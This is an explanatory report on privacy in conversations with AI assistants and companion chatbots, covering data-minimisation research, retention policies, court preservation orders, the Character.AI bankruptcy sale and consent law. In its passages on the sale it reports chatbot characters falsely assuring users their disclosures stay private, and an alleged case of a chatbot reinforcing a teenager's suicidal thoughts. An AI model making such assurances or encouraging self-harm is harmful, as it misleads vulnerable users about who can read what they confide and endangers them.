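The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the first few details the model keeps raise its score the most. The brevity factor lowers the score of long rewrites, because the model might otherwise add extra material to raise its share of needed details. Huang and colleagues found that the model mostly copied the request without the privacy penalty and deleted too much without the reward for keeping details.

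With the full score, the model left unneeded details in 8.0 per cent of general requests and 4.2 per cent of medical ones, but it kept only 59.8 per cent of the needed details in general requests and 71.0 per cent in medical ones. Ngong and colleagues' method kept between 13 and 42 per cent of the needed medical details, depending on the model that ran it. The new model had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on similar requests. Even so, removing facts that a doctor would want is a serious risk.

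GPT-4o answered 79.5 per cent of the original medical questions correctly. Accuracy was 66.7 per cent when the editing model edited the question before it went to the server and the best of three local models wrote the final answer. That local model alone scored 60.7 per cent, so sending an edited question to the server recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost by keeping everything on the device.

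The low leak rates also count only labelled details that survived in recognisable form. A check for subtler problems by another language model found some kind of leak in 68.4 per cent of the new model's rewrites. The most common kind was a combination of details that might identify someone. About 7 per cent of the rewrites also added sensitive details the user had never mentioned. One added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child's sudden illness.

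### How little a server needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much sensitive detail could be removed from a request before the answer got worse. They started with the most heavily edited version that seemed workable and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. In everyday requests to GPT-5, 85.7 per cent of the sensitive details could be removed, and another 8.6 per cent could be made more general, such as "a city" instead of its name. With a very small model, only 19.3 per cent could be removed.

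The details were mainly identifiers such as names, places, dates and employers. The finding therefore suggests that a server rarely needs a user's identity, but it doesn't show that the server could work without a description of the user's worries. It also strengthens the case for running small models locally, because they need more of the original request but can process it without sending it anywhere.

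The search can't protect users because it checks each edited version against the model's answer to the original request, so the model must first receive that request in full. A device would have to predict which details to remove before sending anything. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to make this prediction, the models usually removed too little, often making a detail more general when they could have deleted it.

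Detecting disclosures is simpler than editing them. In *CARE-SD*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) ran models with one to three billion parameters on a laptop to find personal disclosures in interviews about cybersecurity. Their software divides each transcript into short sections, has the model determine first whether a section contains a disclosure and then what kind, and checks that the model can support its answer with a quotation. It labels disclosures but doesn't remove them.

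The best small model had an F1 score of 0.90 for detecting disclosures. This is less impressive than it looks, because 173 of the 229 test answers contained a disclosure. A program that flagged every answer would score

2 × 173 ÷ (2 × 173 + 56) ≈ 0.86

The software helped more with identifying the kind of disclosure, raising the same model's average score from 0.80 to 0.88. The test included only 12 interviews, all on one subject, and the laptop had 64 GB of memory, far more than most household devices have.

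None of these systems has been shown to edit a live spoken conversation. Ngong and colleagues worked mainly with single messages in English, and their system can't follow a conversation that changes topic, such as from mental health to money. People typing can review an edit before they send it, but having to approve every spoken sentence would make conversation almost impossible. A device could remove obvious identifiers automatically and ask about other details only when a user's request involves a server.

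Judging every detail by whether a task needs it also overlooks why the person shared it and where it might go next. Both editing systems draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately between particular people in a particular setting. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that developers often reduce this theory to minimisation. The woman may have mentioned her brother's illness because she wanted to tell someone, and an editor that treats it as irrelevant would overlook that. A detail that the assistant does need for the task could still end up with an advertiser.

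### Limiting what the assistant asks

As well as editing information after a person reveals it, an assistant could avoid drawing it out. Even a short follow-up question like Ellie's can prompt a long and personal answer. There is a reason to ask such questions in a mental health interview, but not when setting an alarm.

The case for limiting what an assistant asks is strong when a question serves no purpose the user has chosen. If the assistant doesn't ask, there is no answer to edit, store or leak, and even the best editing systems still make frequent mistakes. The railway ruling also suggests that companies can't demand an answer just because it might be useful. Nor can companies rely on users to hold back by themselves.

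But questions can also be kind. If someone mentions a brother's chemotherapy, an assistant that replies only "Your alarm is set" may seem callous. Some people use companion chatbots for intimate conversation and want to be asked about their lives. A strict ban on such questions would overrule their choice by treating this purpose as illegitimate. It would also miss much of the private information in text chats, such as documents and addresses that people supply unprompted for a task.

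A workable limit would distinguish between following the user's lead and opening a new intimate subject. "That sounds hard. Do you want to talk about it?" leaves the choice with the woman. Asking whether her brother's illness has strained her marriage chooses a new subject for her, and the answer wouldn't help her talk to her manager. Before an assistant asks about a sensitive subject, its designer should be able to say how the answer would change what the assistant does. A company whose product offers intimate conversation should make that a separate purpose that users choose, and not use it to justify questions for advertising.

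The same limit should cover indirect ways of getting people to disclose, such as the assistant making up personal confidences of its own. Regulators could test compliance by running scripted conversations and counting the intimate questions the assistant asks unprompted. This would be fairly easy because testers can hear the questions, unlike a hidden mood score.

### Personalisation

Some requests depend on personal details. Ngong and colleagues describe a man who wanted a funny, romantic Valentine's poem for his wife, Gili. Their system kept her name but removed the fact that she was his wife and any mention of Valentine's Day. The edit scored full marks for privacy but only 0.5 for usefulness. The relationship was necessary for the poem, so proper minimisation would have kept it.

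A stronger objection is that an assistant can't know in advance which details will be useful later, and forgetting one can put users off, as it did the student whose voice agent forgot their cat's name. The assistant could keep such details in a short note that the user can read and correct, without storing a transcript of every conversation. Personalisation may also help less than companies expect while giving them more data to protect, since memory increased disclosure in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment without improving people's ratings.

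### Suicide risk

A user who mentions suicide may need help at once, so an assistant has good reason to check what people say for signs of danger. The check should run before any editing, which might remove the crucial sentence as an unneeded health detail. It can run during the conversation, so it doesn't require a permanent archive. The evidence on depression doesn't support adding a camera for this purpose, given how little SIGMA gained from video.

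Minimisation makes some warning signs harder to detect. A sentence that seems harmless alone may be alarming after three weeks of similar ones, and a company that deletes conversations can't go back to find the cases its check missed. A clinical service could justify keeping more if its stated purpose is to monitor patients over time. In a general assistant, constant monitoring might discourage the people it aims to help from disclosing. The belief that someone was listening seemed to have that effect with Ellie, although that experiment didn't test automatic alerts.

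### Accessibility

The EDPB notes that people with disabilities could be among those who benefit most from voice assistants. Some will need an assistant to process more data. A deaf person who signs needs the camera to capture hand movements, and someone with slurred speech may need the assistant to store a model of their voice so that it can understand them.

Using a camera or voice model for people who need one because of a disability is compatible with data minimisation, which requires data to be adequate as well as limited. A yes-or-no speech signal would be inadequate for a conversation in sign language. The company should offer the camera or voice model as a setting rather than switch it on for everyone, and users should be able to choose it without explaining their disability. The EDPB recommends that voice models used to identify users be created and stored only on the users' own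 devices, and the same protection would suit a model that helps with unclear speech.

### Improving the model

Companies also want recordings and transcripts to train their systems. The EDPB treats training as a separate purpose from carrying out a request. An assistant can set tonight's alarm without adding the conversation to a training set, so the company can't cite the request as a reason to keep the conversation for training. If staff review conversations to improve the service, the EDPB says they should receive only the data they strictly need, with identifying details replaced by codes.

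EU data protection law may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced a position on simplifying the rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make AI training easier, and that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the changes would create "massive loopholes for AI".

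Even if companies could more easily get permission to train on users' conversations, that would not show that they need every conversation. They could use recordings from paid volunteers, or invented conversations about subjects that people rarely agree to discuss. Volunteers may not represent everyone, and a system trained without people who have unusual accents or speech difficulties will probably serve them worse. That is a good reason to recruit and pay those people, but not to keep audio from every user's home.

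## Retention: how long conversations are kept and who can obtain them

Once a company has stored a conversation, the surest way to protect it is to delete it. Suppose someone has one intimate conversation a week with an assistant. If the company deletes each one after 30 days, it holds about 4 at any time. If it keeps them all, it holds about 260 after five years:

conversations on file = conversations per week × weeks kept

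The retention period therefore limits how much a single leak can expose. It also affects the chance that any particular conversation gets out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of a hack, lawsuit or sale that puts its stored chats in front of strangers. A conversation kept for 30 days has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being on file when that happens. For one kept for five years, the chance is

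1 − (1 − 0.05)^5 ≈ 23 per cent

A long file also reveals more than the same conversations read separately, because a reader can combine details from different months to work out who the person is.

### The copies of a conversation

One conversation can leave several copies, and deleting it doesn't erase all of them. Suppose the woman who mentioned her brother's chemotherapy had used an assistant that stored everything. When she deletes the chat from her history, it disappears from her screen at once and from the company's main servers later, often within 30 days. Companies also back up their databases. They rarely edit a backup, so her chat stays there until a newer backup overwrites it, which at Google can take up to six months.

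The assistant may also have saved a memory note, such as "brother is having chemotherapy". In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation does not delete saved memories, so she would have to find and delete the note as well.

She cannot delete other copies. If software flags a conversation as dangerous, the company may keep the text and a risk score for years. Companies also give samples of conversations to human reviewers, usually after detaching them from the user's account. This makes a conversation harder to trace, but the company may then be unable to find it when the user asks to have it deleted. The text could still identify her if it names her brother and his hospital.

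Training data are the hardest to remove. A company can drop a conversation from the data for its next model, but the current model has already been trained on it. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) notes that models can retain personal information from their training and that people can sometimes recover it. Most conversations probably can't be recovered this way, but deleting the original doesn't show that the model retains none of it.

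The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has occasionally ordered companies to destroy models as a penalty for misusing data. It ordered the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built on its users' biometric data. In 2022 it gave a similar order to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, covering any models built on data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. An ordinary deletion request does not require a company to destroy its models.

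### What the providers' policies allow

| Assistant | Chats the user doesn't delete | Other periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | No time limit | Deleted and temporary chats: up to 30 days, or longer for legal or security reasons |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No time limit | Deleted chats: up to 30 days. Data used for training, if the user allows it: up to 5 years. Flagged chats: up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 |
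| Gemini (Google) | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | With saved activity off: 72 hours. Chats seen by human reviewers: up to 3 years |
| Meta AI (Meta) | No fixed period | Voice recordings from smart glasses: up to 1 year |

*Consumer policies in late 2025. Companies revise them often.*

The companion app Replika also set no fixed retention period, and its maker kept data for as long as it considered necessary. This gives users little idea of how much data the company holds, even though the app invites especially intimate conversation.

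At OpenAI and Anthropic, the 30-day retention period begins only when the user deletes a chat, so if someone never deletes anything, the company may still have all their chats, back to the first. The participants who donated their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues could provide almost three years of chats because OpenAI still had them.

OpenAI kept the audio and video from voice conversations for as long as the transcript remained in the user's history. An assistant can usually continue a conversation from the transcript alone, so keeping the recordings increases what a leak would expose, with little benefit to the user.

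### Court orders that stop deletion

A court order can also prevent a company from keeping its deletion promises. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles for users, and argued that OpenAI was losing evidence as people deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

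The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and many business customers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep it for an unrelated copyright case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

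In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers had to keep the conversations confidential, but removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity when people describe their lives in detail.

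Business customers with "zero data retention" agreements were exempt, because OpenAI didn't store their conversations. Users with ordinary accounts couldn't rely on confidentiality. American courts generally protect what patients tell a psychotherapist in confidence, but they have no established equivalent for what people tell a chatbot.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, sometimes for months, and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company behind it, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it would close the platform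 if it could not find a suitable buyer.

Users had reason to think their conversations were private. When two consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The states quoted this in their first court filing, on 14 October. Later that month, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted another chatbot's claim to be "a safe, confidential space to share openly". The language model that produced these sentences had no control over the company's data, but users had no easy way to know that.

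The company told users in its written policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed it to transfer their information if the business was sold. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". The two statements are compatible only if selling the business doesn't count as selling the information it holds, a distinction few users would have drawn.

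The date of the policy matters too. If a company's privacy policy on the day it files for bankruptcy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code requires it to keep to the policy or get the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. Character Technologies updated its policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer, and filed for bankruptcy in October. The bankruptcy office wanted the company to explain what earlier versions had allowed and whether users had received enough notice of the changes.

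The court agreed to appoint an ombudsman, and the bankruptcy office chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the role as advising the court on how any sale would affect users' privacy. The ombudsman can recommend conditions, but Judge Brendan Shannon makes the decision.

### The terms of the sale

In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.ai and its data. Rijo found that the company's standard sale contract included none of them (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

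On 14 November, Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for Character.ai, at $10 million. The bidder had existed for one day. Rijo (2026) examined the contract the two companies signed in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order letting users' chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character Technologies' promises about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

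Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 20 November to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises their case. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, each linked to a profile and an IP address. It also included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data without telling anyone.

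Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy until users agreed to a change, but the attorneys general thought the contract would free the buyer from the policy. The terms Rijo describes make their concern reasonable. General consumer protection and privacy laws would still apply to the buyer, but users would be safer if the court wrote specific duties into its order.

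The bidder's backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, which weakened one objection. The bankruptcy office and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the choice of opening bidder, and the judge approved it, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But knowing who is buying the chats doesn't restrict what the buyer can do with them.

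The company held the auction at the start of December and announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, but the licence doesn't cover the app or users' chats.

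The company denied that it was selling data "to a data buyer". It said chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would receive no under-18 accounts or associated data. Excluding minors' data is a large concession to the attorneys general. The company's argument about adults has some merit, since many users would be upset to lose months of conversation with a favourite character. But their wish to keep their chats doesn't justify letting the buyer use those chats for other purposes.

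The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. The sale includes the AI models, which the company acknowledges training on users' interactions. Jones therefore argues that the court should find out how the company built the models before it lets anyone buy them. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The company also didn't explain in its announcement what would happen to the excluded data, which could remain in storage.

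Delaying the sale could lead the platform to close. At the reported rate of losses, the winning bidder's cash would cover about three months of operation, and if the platform closed, adults would lose their chats as well. The court could reduce this risk by approving the sale of the app now and holding back the disputed data and models, although the app might be worth much less without its models.

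As of 5 December 2026, the court had not decided whether to approve the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. Until then, users could still download their data and delete their accounts (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale*).

The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a recent precedent. The company had about 13 million customers and proposed to sell its business to a non-profit headed by its co-founder, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*. The court approved the sale that June, after the buyer committed to following the existing privacy policies. This suggests that the Delaware court could allow the chats to be transferred but attach conditions. However, the 23andMe buyer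 had publicly accepted such duties, whereas the November contract for Character.AI required an order that imposed no obligations the buyer hadn't agreed to.

### Shorter storage by default

A rule could require companies to delete ordinary conversations after 30 days unless the user chooses to keep them. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025, so most of the minors' chats in the proposed sale were probably about a year old or older. If the company had deleted them after 30 days, the states would have had far less to dispute.

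When conversations are deleted, users mainly lose continuity. Someone who uses an assistant to cope with depression may want it to know what helped last spring. They could choose to save particular conversations, or keep only a memory note. A clinic may have a legal duty to keep patient records for years, and it should keep what that duty requires, under medical confidentiality. A company shouldn't keep chats on the same grounds just because its character poses as a therapist.

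Safety investigations are a harder problem, because early deletion can destroy evidence against the company. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties have since settled. A parent in her position may need the conversations to find out what happened, and may not know to ask for them within 30 days.

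A company could preserve an account as soon as someone reports a death or serious harm, and keep flagged conversations in a separate store that only safety investigators can open. Anthropic already sets a separate two-year limit for flagged chats. Some evidence would still disappear if neither software nor a person noticed the danger in time. For companion apps, whose most talkative users may also be the most vulnerable, keeping conversations for six months or a year by default could be a better compromise than 30 days.

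Court orders would override any default, but a judge can limit the damage by asking for a sample before ordering a company to keep everything. In the *New York Times* case, the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to hand over were a small part of what it had stored. Companies should tell users promptly when an order suspends deletion, so that users can decide whether to keep confiding in the assistant.

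### Recordings and inferred data

Raw audio and video reveal more than a transcript, so they need a shorter retention limit. The company could delete them as soon as the user has had a chance to correct the transcript, with little loss of continuity.

An investigator might need a recording to judge whether an assistant's tone was threatening or seductive. The company could therefore keep the relevant clip with a flagged transcript and delete the rest of the audio. Illinois's biometric law already sets a similar limit for voiceprints and face scans, which companies must destroy once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary recordings.

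Deleting a conversation should also delete whatever software inferred from it. Otherwise a user could erase every message about a bad month and remain labelled as a suicide risk. The original package in the Character.AI sale included the company's risk scores, which shows how such a label can pass to a buyer.

There is a case for keeping some scores longer than the text, as Anthropic's policy allows. A score reveals less than a full conversation and can help a company recognise someone who repeatedly tries to misuse its system. But without the text, nobody can check whether the score was right. Companies could keep scores that flag deliberate misuse, such as attempts to build a weapon, and delete guesses about a user's health or mood when they delete the conversation. If a company needs to keep a health-related score for an investigation or lawsuit, it should also keep the passage that produced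 it.

### Limits on sale and transfer

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots bars suppliers from selling or sharing what Utah users type, or health information that identifies them. It makes exceptions for some health information, for instance when a contractor needs it to make the chatbot work, or when a healthcare provider asks for it and the user consents, which allows for continuity of care.

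The law covers chatbots that a supplier presents as offering therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can offer it. Character.AI's therapist characters might qualify, but a friend or romantic partner character probably wouldn't, even if the user told it the same things. A rule based on the content of the conversation would protect more people, but it would require the company to search everyone's chats for sensitive subjects. A simpler rule would cover all conversations with assistants that offer companionship or emotional support.

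Under a complete ban on transfers, users who want to keep using an assistant could lose their histories when the company is sold. Saubestre suggests that users should at least have to opt in before their data go to a buyer. The buyer could take over the app with existing chats locked until each user signed in and chose to unlock theirs. After perhaps 90 days, the seller would delete any chats still locked. People who rely on the assistant could then keep their histories, and the contents of forgotten accounts wouldn't be sold without their owners' knowledge.

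Opting in should cover only continued use of the service. The Consumer Federation of America warned the Delaware court that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, *What the therapist bot heard*, 2026). A buyer who wants to run the platform can accept a ban on those uses. If the ban lowers the price, creditors lose money, but part of the higher price would have come from uses that the company had given users reason to think it didn't allow.

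When a company is sold, some of its chats will also be evidence in lawsuits or investigations. The court could leave those chats with an independent custodian until the cases end, so that they aren't deleted by the buyer or to meet a deletion deadline. The custodian would not be allowed to use them for training or advertising.

A state ban may not be enough in bankruptcy. The headings of the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the 23andMe case indicate that the court had to consider whether federal bankruptcy law overrides state restrictions on transferring personal information. Congress could remove the doubt by making section 363 protect intimate conversations whatever the company's privacy policy allows. The section's special limits now depend on that policy, which the company can rewrite before it files.

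## Consent when people do not know in advance what they will say

When people accept an assistant's privacy policy, they don't know what they will later say, and they may be wrong about who will be able to read it. Someone who accepts the policy in January may not mention an affair or a panic attack until March. Companies often cite this agreement to justify keeping and reusing conversations.

The argument that this kind of consent is inadequate has four steps:

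1. People may disclose more when they believe no person is watching.
2. Recording, human review or reuse can make that belief false.
3. Agreement that rests on a false belief is not informed.
4. Correcting the belief may make people disclose less, and so reduce the clinical benefit of asking them.

Each of the four steps needs qualifying. If they all held as stated, a clinic that uses a virtual interviewer would have to choose between being honest with patients and learning about their symptoms, but the actual choice is less stark.

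### Who is watching, and when

The 2014 experiment with Ellie supports the first step only for live observers, and someone who reads the transcript later may inhibit people less.

If a human reviewer reads the transcript a week later, a user who believed that nobody was listening during the conversation was right, but one who believed that nobody would ever read it was wrong.

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "weak access", in which another party acquires someone's information, from "strong access", in which another subject perceives or understands it. A company that stores an unopened transcript has weak access, and an employee who reads it has strong access. Weak access can still harm someone, for example if an algorithm uses the information to refuse them a mortgage. A company could therefore truthfully promise that no person will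 read a conversation and still use it in ways the user would object to.

Review is also a matter of probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers read one conversation in 10,000. Someone who has one intimate conversation a week for five years has 260 in total, so the chance that a person reads at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^260 ≈ 2.6 per cent

Probably nobody will read this user's chats, but it is possible for someone to do so. A notice containing only the sentence "our staff may read your conversations" would correct the mistaken belief that nobody can, but could make the user overestimate the risk.

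### What users believe

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports on 21 people who discussed their mental health with general-purpose chatbots. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how a company might store or use what they had said. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies only to certain health care providers and their business associates, and most chatbot services fall outside it. Seven participants thought that health regulations such as HIPAA covered their conversations, and one reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should follow the same laws.

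The group is too small to show how common these mistakes are, but they are serious. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that lawyers can subpoena chatbot conversations, and that the terms of service allow companies to share them and train models on them. A user who expects a doctor's confidentiality is therefore wrong about who can see what they disclose and how it can be used.

Other users see the risk and accept it. One of the 21 said "the benefits outweigh the risks", and a participant in the later study used Claude for nearly everything related to mental health because they thought its maker protected data better. Those decisions look much more like real consent, as long as the protections are what the user thinks they are.

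People can consent to something without understanding all of it, as patients do when they agree to surgery without knowing how the anaesthetic works. A false belief undermines consent if correcting it would have changed the person's decision. A company bears more of the blame if it encouraged the belief, as Character.AI did when one of its characters promised that a conversation would stay private. In principle, researchers can test whether a belief affects people's decisions by correcting it and seeing what they do.

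### Whether an honest notice reduces disclosure

The way a chatbot describes its memory can change how comfortable people feel. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a companion who remembered earlier conversations with one that introduced itself as a stranger each time. Each participant had an emotional conversation with their chatbot on one day and a factual one on another. When the emotional conversation came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the "stranger", which some associated with anonymity and less judgement. When the factual conversation came first, comfort did not differ between the two chatbots, and people enjoyed the "companion" more.

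Neither version gave a privacy notice, and feeling comfortable is not the same as disclosing more. But people seem to have treated "we have never met" as a kind of protection. It isn't, because a company can keep every transcript even if its chatbot greets the person as a stranger every day.

In the American military, people who answered anonymously reported far more symptoms than official screening found, which is stronger evidence that what people disclose depends on who will read it. People would probably hold back a lot if a notice told them that an employer may read the conversation, but being told that a contractor may see an extract without a name might have much less effect.

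None of these studies tested the kind of notice an assistant would show, so they give no good estimate of how much it would reduce disclosure. A direct test would randomly assign people to a virtual interviewer with no notice, a notice that someone is listening live, or a notice that nobody is listening but staff may read the transcript later. It should also include a group that is prompted to think about privacy but told nothing new, because a reminder alone could make people cautious. *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* used a suitable method for this, asking one randomly chosen group about their privacy concerns before the survey reached its private questions.

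If people disclose less after reading the notice, that does not necessarily mean the notice is a bad idea. Some of them had been disclosing only because they were mistaken, and their consent was worth the least. But people may also overreact to the notice. Someone who is thinking about suicide could stay silent because of a tiny chance that a stranger will read an anonymous extract, and lose help that they would have wanted.

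The clinical loss from informing patients is also uncertain, because nobody measured how many of the extra symptoms service members reported to the virtual interviewer would have led to a diagnosis. That makes it hard to argue that a clinic needs patients to stay misinformed.

### Agreeing before there is anything to agree to

People who sign up for an assistant can't know what they will end up telling it, even if they understand the privacy policy perfectly. New psychotherapy patients don't know what will come up in the tenth session either, but they can still consent because the therapist may use what they say only for a few purposes that they understand in advance. With many assistants, users also don't know how the company will use what they say. Limiting those uses would do more to solve the problem than asking users to predict their own conversations.

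The problem is also smaller in a structured interview than in open chat. Ellie's designers knew which questions would touch on trauma or guilt, so they could have put a notice just before them. The designer of a companion app can't do this, because a user may bring up a bereavement at any point, even while asking for a recipe.

### What EU law requires

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Article 7, which EdLaw's *Lawful bases, consent and special categories* reproduces, gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time. The company must tell them about this right before they agree, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. When judging whether consent is free, regulators must consider whether the company offers a service only to people who accept data use that the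 service doesn't need. A company whose assistant refused to talk to anyone who opted out of training would therefore have difficulty relying on consent.

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bans the processing of data about matters such as health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent "for one or more specified purposes". People therefore consent to purposes rather than to particular facts, which partly solves the problem of not knowing in advance what they will say. Someone can validly agree that an assistant may use health information to reply to them before they have mentioned any illness. But a vague purpose such as "improving our services" gives them little idea of what they are accepting.

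For ordinary personal data, companies can rely on legal grounds other than consent, including a contract with the user or a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests don't outweigh. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), AI companies already often claim a legitimate interest in training on personal data, although this is legally disputed. The position that EU governments agreed in October would write this ground into the GDPR, so that companies could develop and run AI systems without asking for consent. The change isn't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. If it passes, it will matter to many European users how easily they can object to training, because companies won't have to ask them first.

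When an online service relies on consent, Article 8 of the GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise it for anyone under 16, although countries can lower the age to 13. A parent who agrees at sign-up knows even less than the child about what the child will later confide.

### The Replika decision

Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, offered one answer to the timing problem. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the app in February 2023. Its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records Luka's response that it did not collect sensitive data at all. Luka argued that users shared such information spontaneously, and that doing so counted as explicit consent under Article 9.

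Users tell a companion about an illness to get a reply, and doing so does not settle whether the company may use the information to develop its model. A spontaneous remark also does not show that the user knew they could withdraw consent. Luka's argument treats disclosure as agreement, but research on disclosure gives reason to doubt this, since people may open up because the conversation feels private. The argument would also make it unnecessary to ask anyone for consent in advance.

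The Garante did not rule on this argument. It found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for each of its uses of data, and that the privacy policy in force in February 2023 was inadequate. The policy did not distinguish between using messages to hold a conversation and using them to develop the language model. Italian users could read it only in English. The service was for adults, but users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to sign up, and the app did not block those who said they were children.

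Luka told the Garante that it improved its model using short, shuffled extracts of conversations, with names, addresses and similar identifiers removed. It said it did not use conversations for advertising, but it did use human reviewers when evaluating the model and developing filters. The 2022 policy did not explain these practices, so a user who read it could not have given informed consent to them.

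The Garante's press release announced a €5 million fine and a separate investigation into how Luka trains its model. Luka's appeal was pending when the regulator published the decision. Jurisdiction could be an issue because Luka said it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge, though the Garante found no evidence of one. In March 2026, a Rome court annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). For now, the Replika decision is good authority that companies must explain each use of a conversation, but it does not settle whether consent at sign-up can cover what people confide later.

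### State laws in the United States

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. It also requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, a warning that companion chatbots may not suit minors.

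By September 2026, 12 states had companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to AI. But someone who learns that no person is writing the replies may wrongly conclude that no person will read the messages. To protect privacy, companies should also use these notices to tell users who can see the conversation.

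Several of the laws also forbid chatbots from claiming to be mental health professionals. This matters for consent because people associate therapists with confidentiality, and one of the 21 users interviewed about mental health chats equated ChatGPT with a licensed professional.

California's second law, Adam's Law, deals with children's data more directly. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law may cover general-purpose chatbots that can remember users and meet their social needs, but it exempts stand-alone voice assistants. The rules could therefore apply to an animated companion but not to a smart speaker, even if a child confides the same things to both.

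The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), relies much less on consent than on prohibitions and defaults:

- Companies may not sell the personal information that a chatbot gathers from a child, or use what the child says about themselves to target advertising.
- They may use or share that information only to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety or security, or meet legal needs.
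- Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, and only a parent can change this.
- If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the company must tell the child that it may notify the parent about signs of danger.

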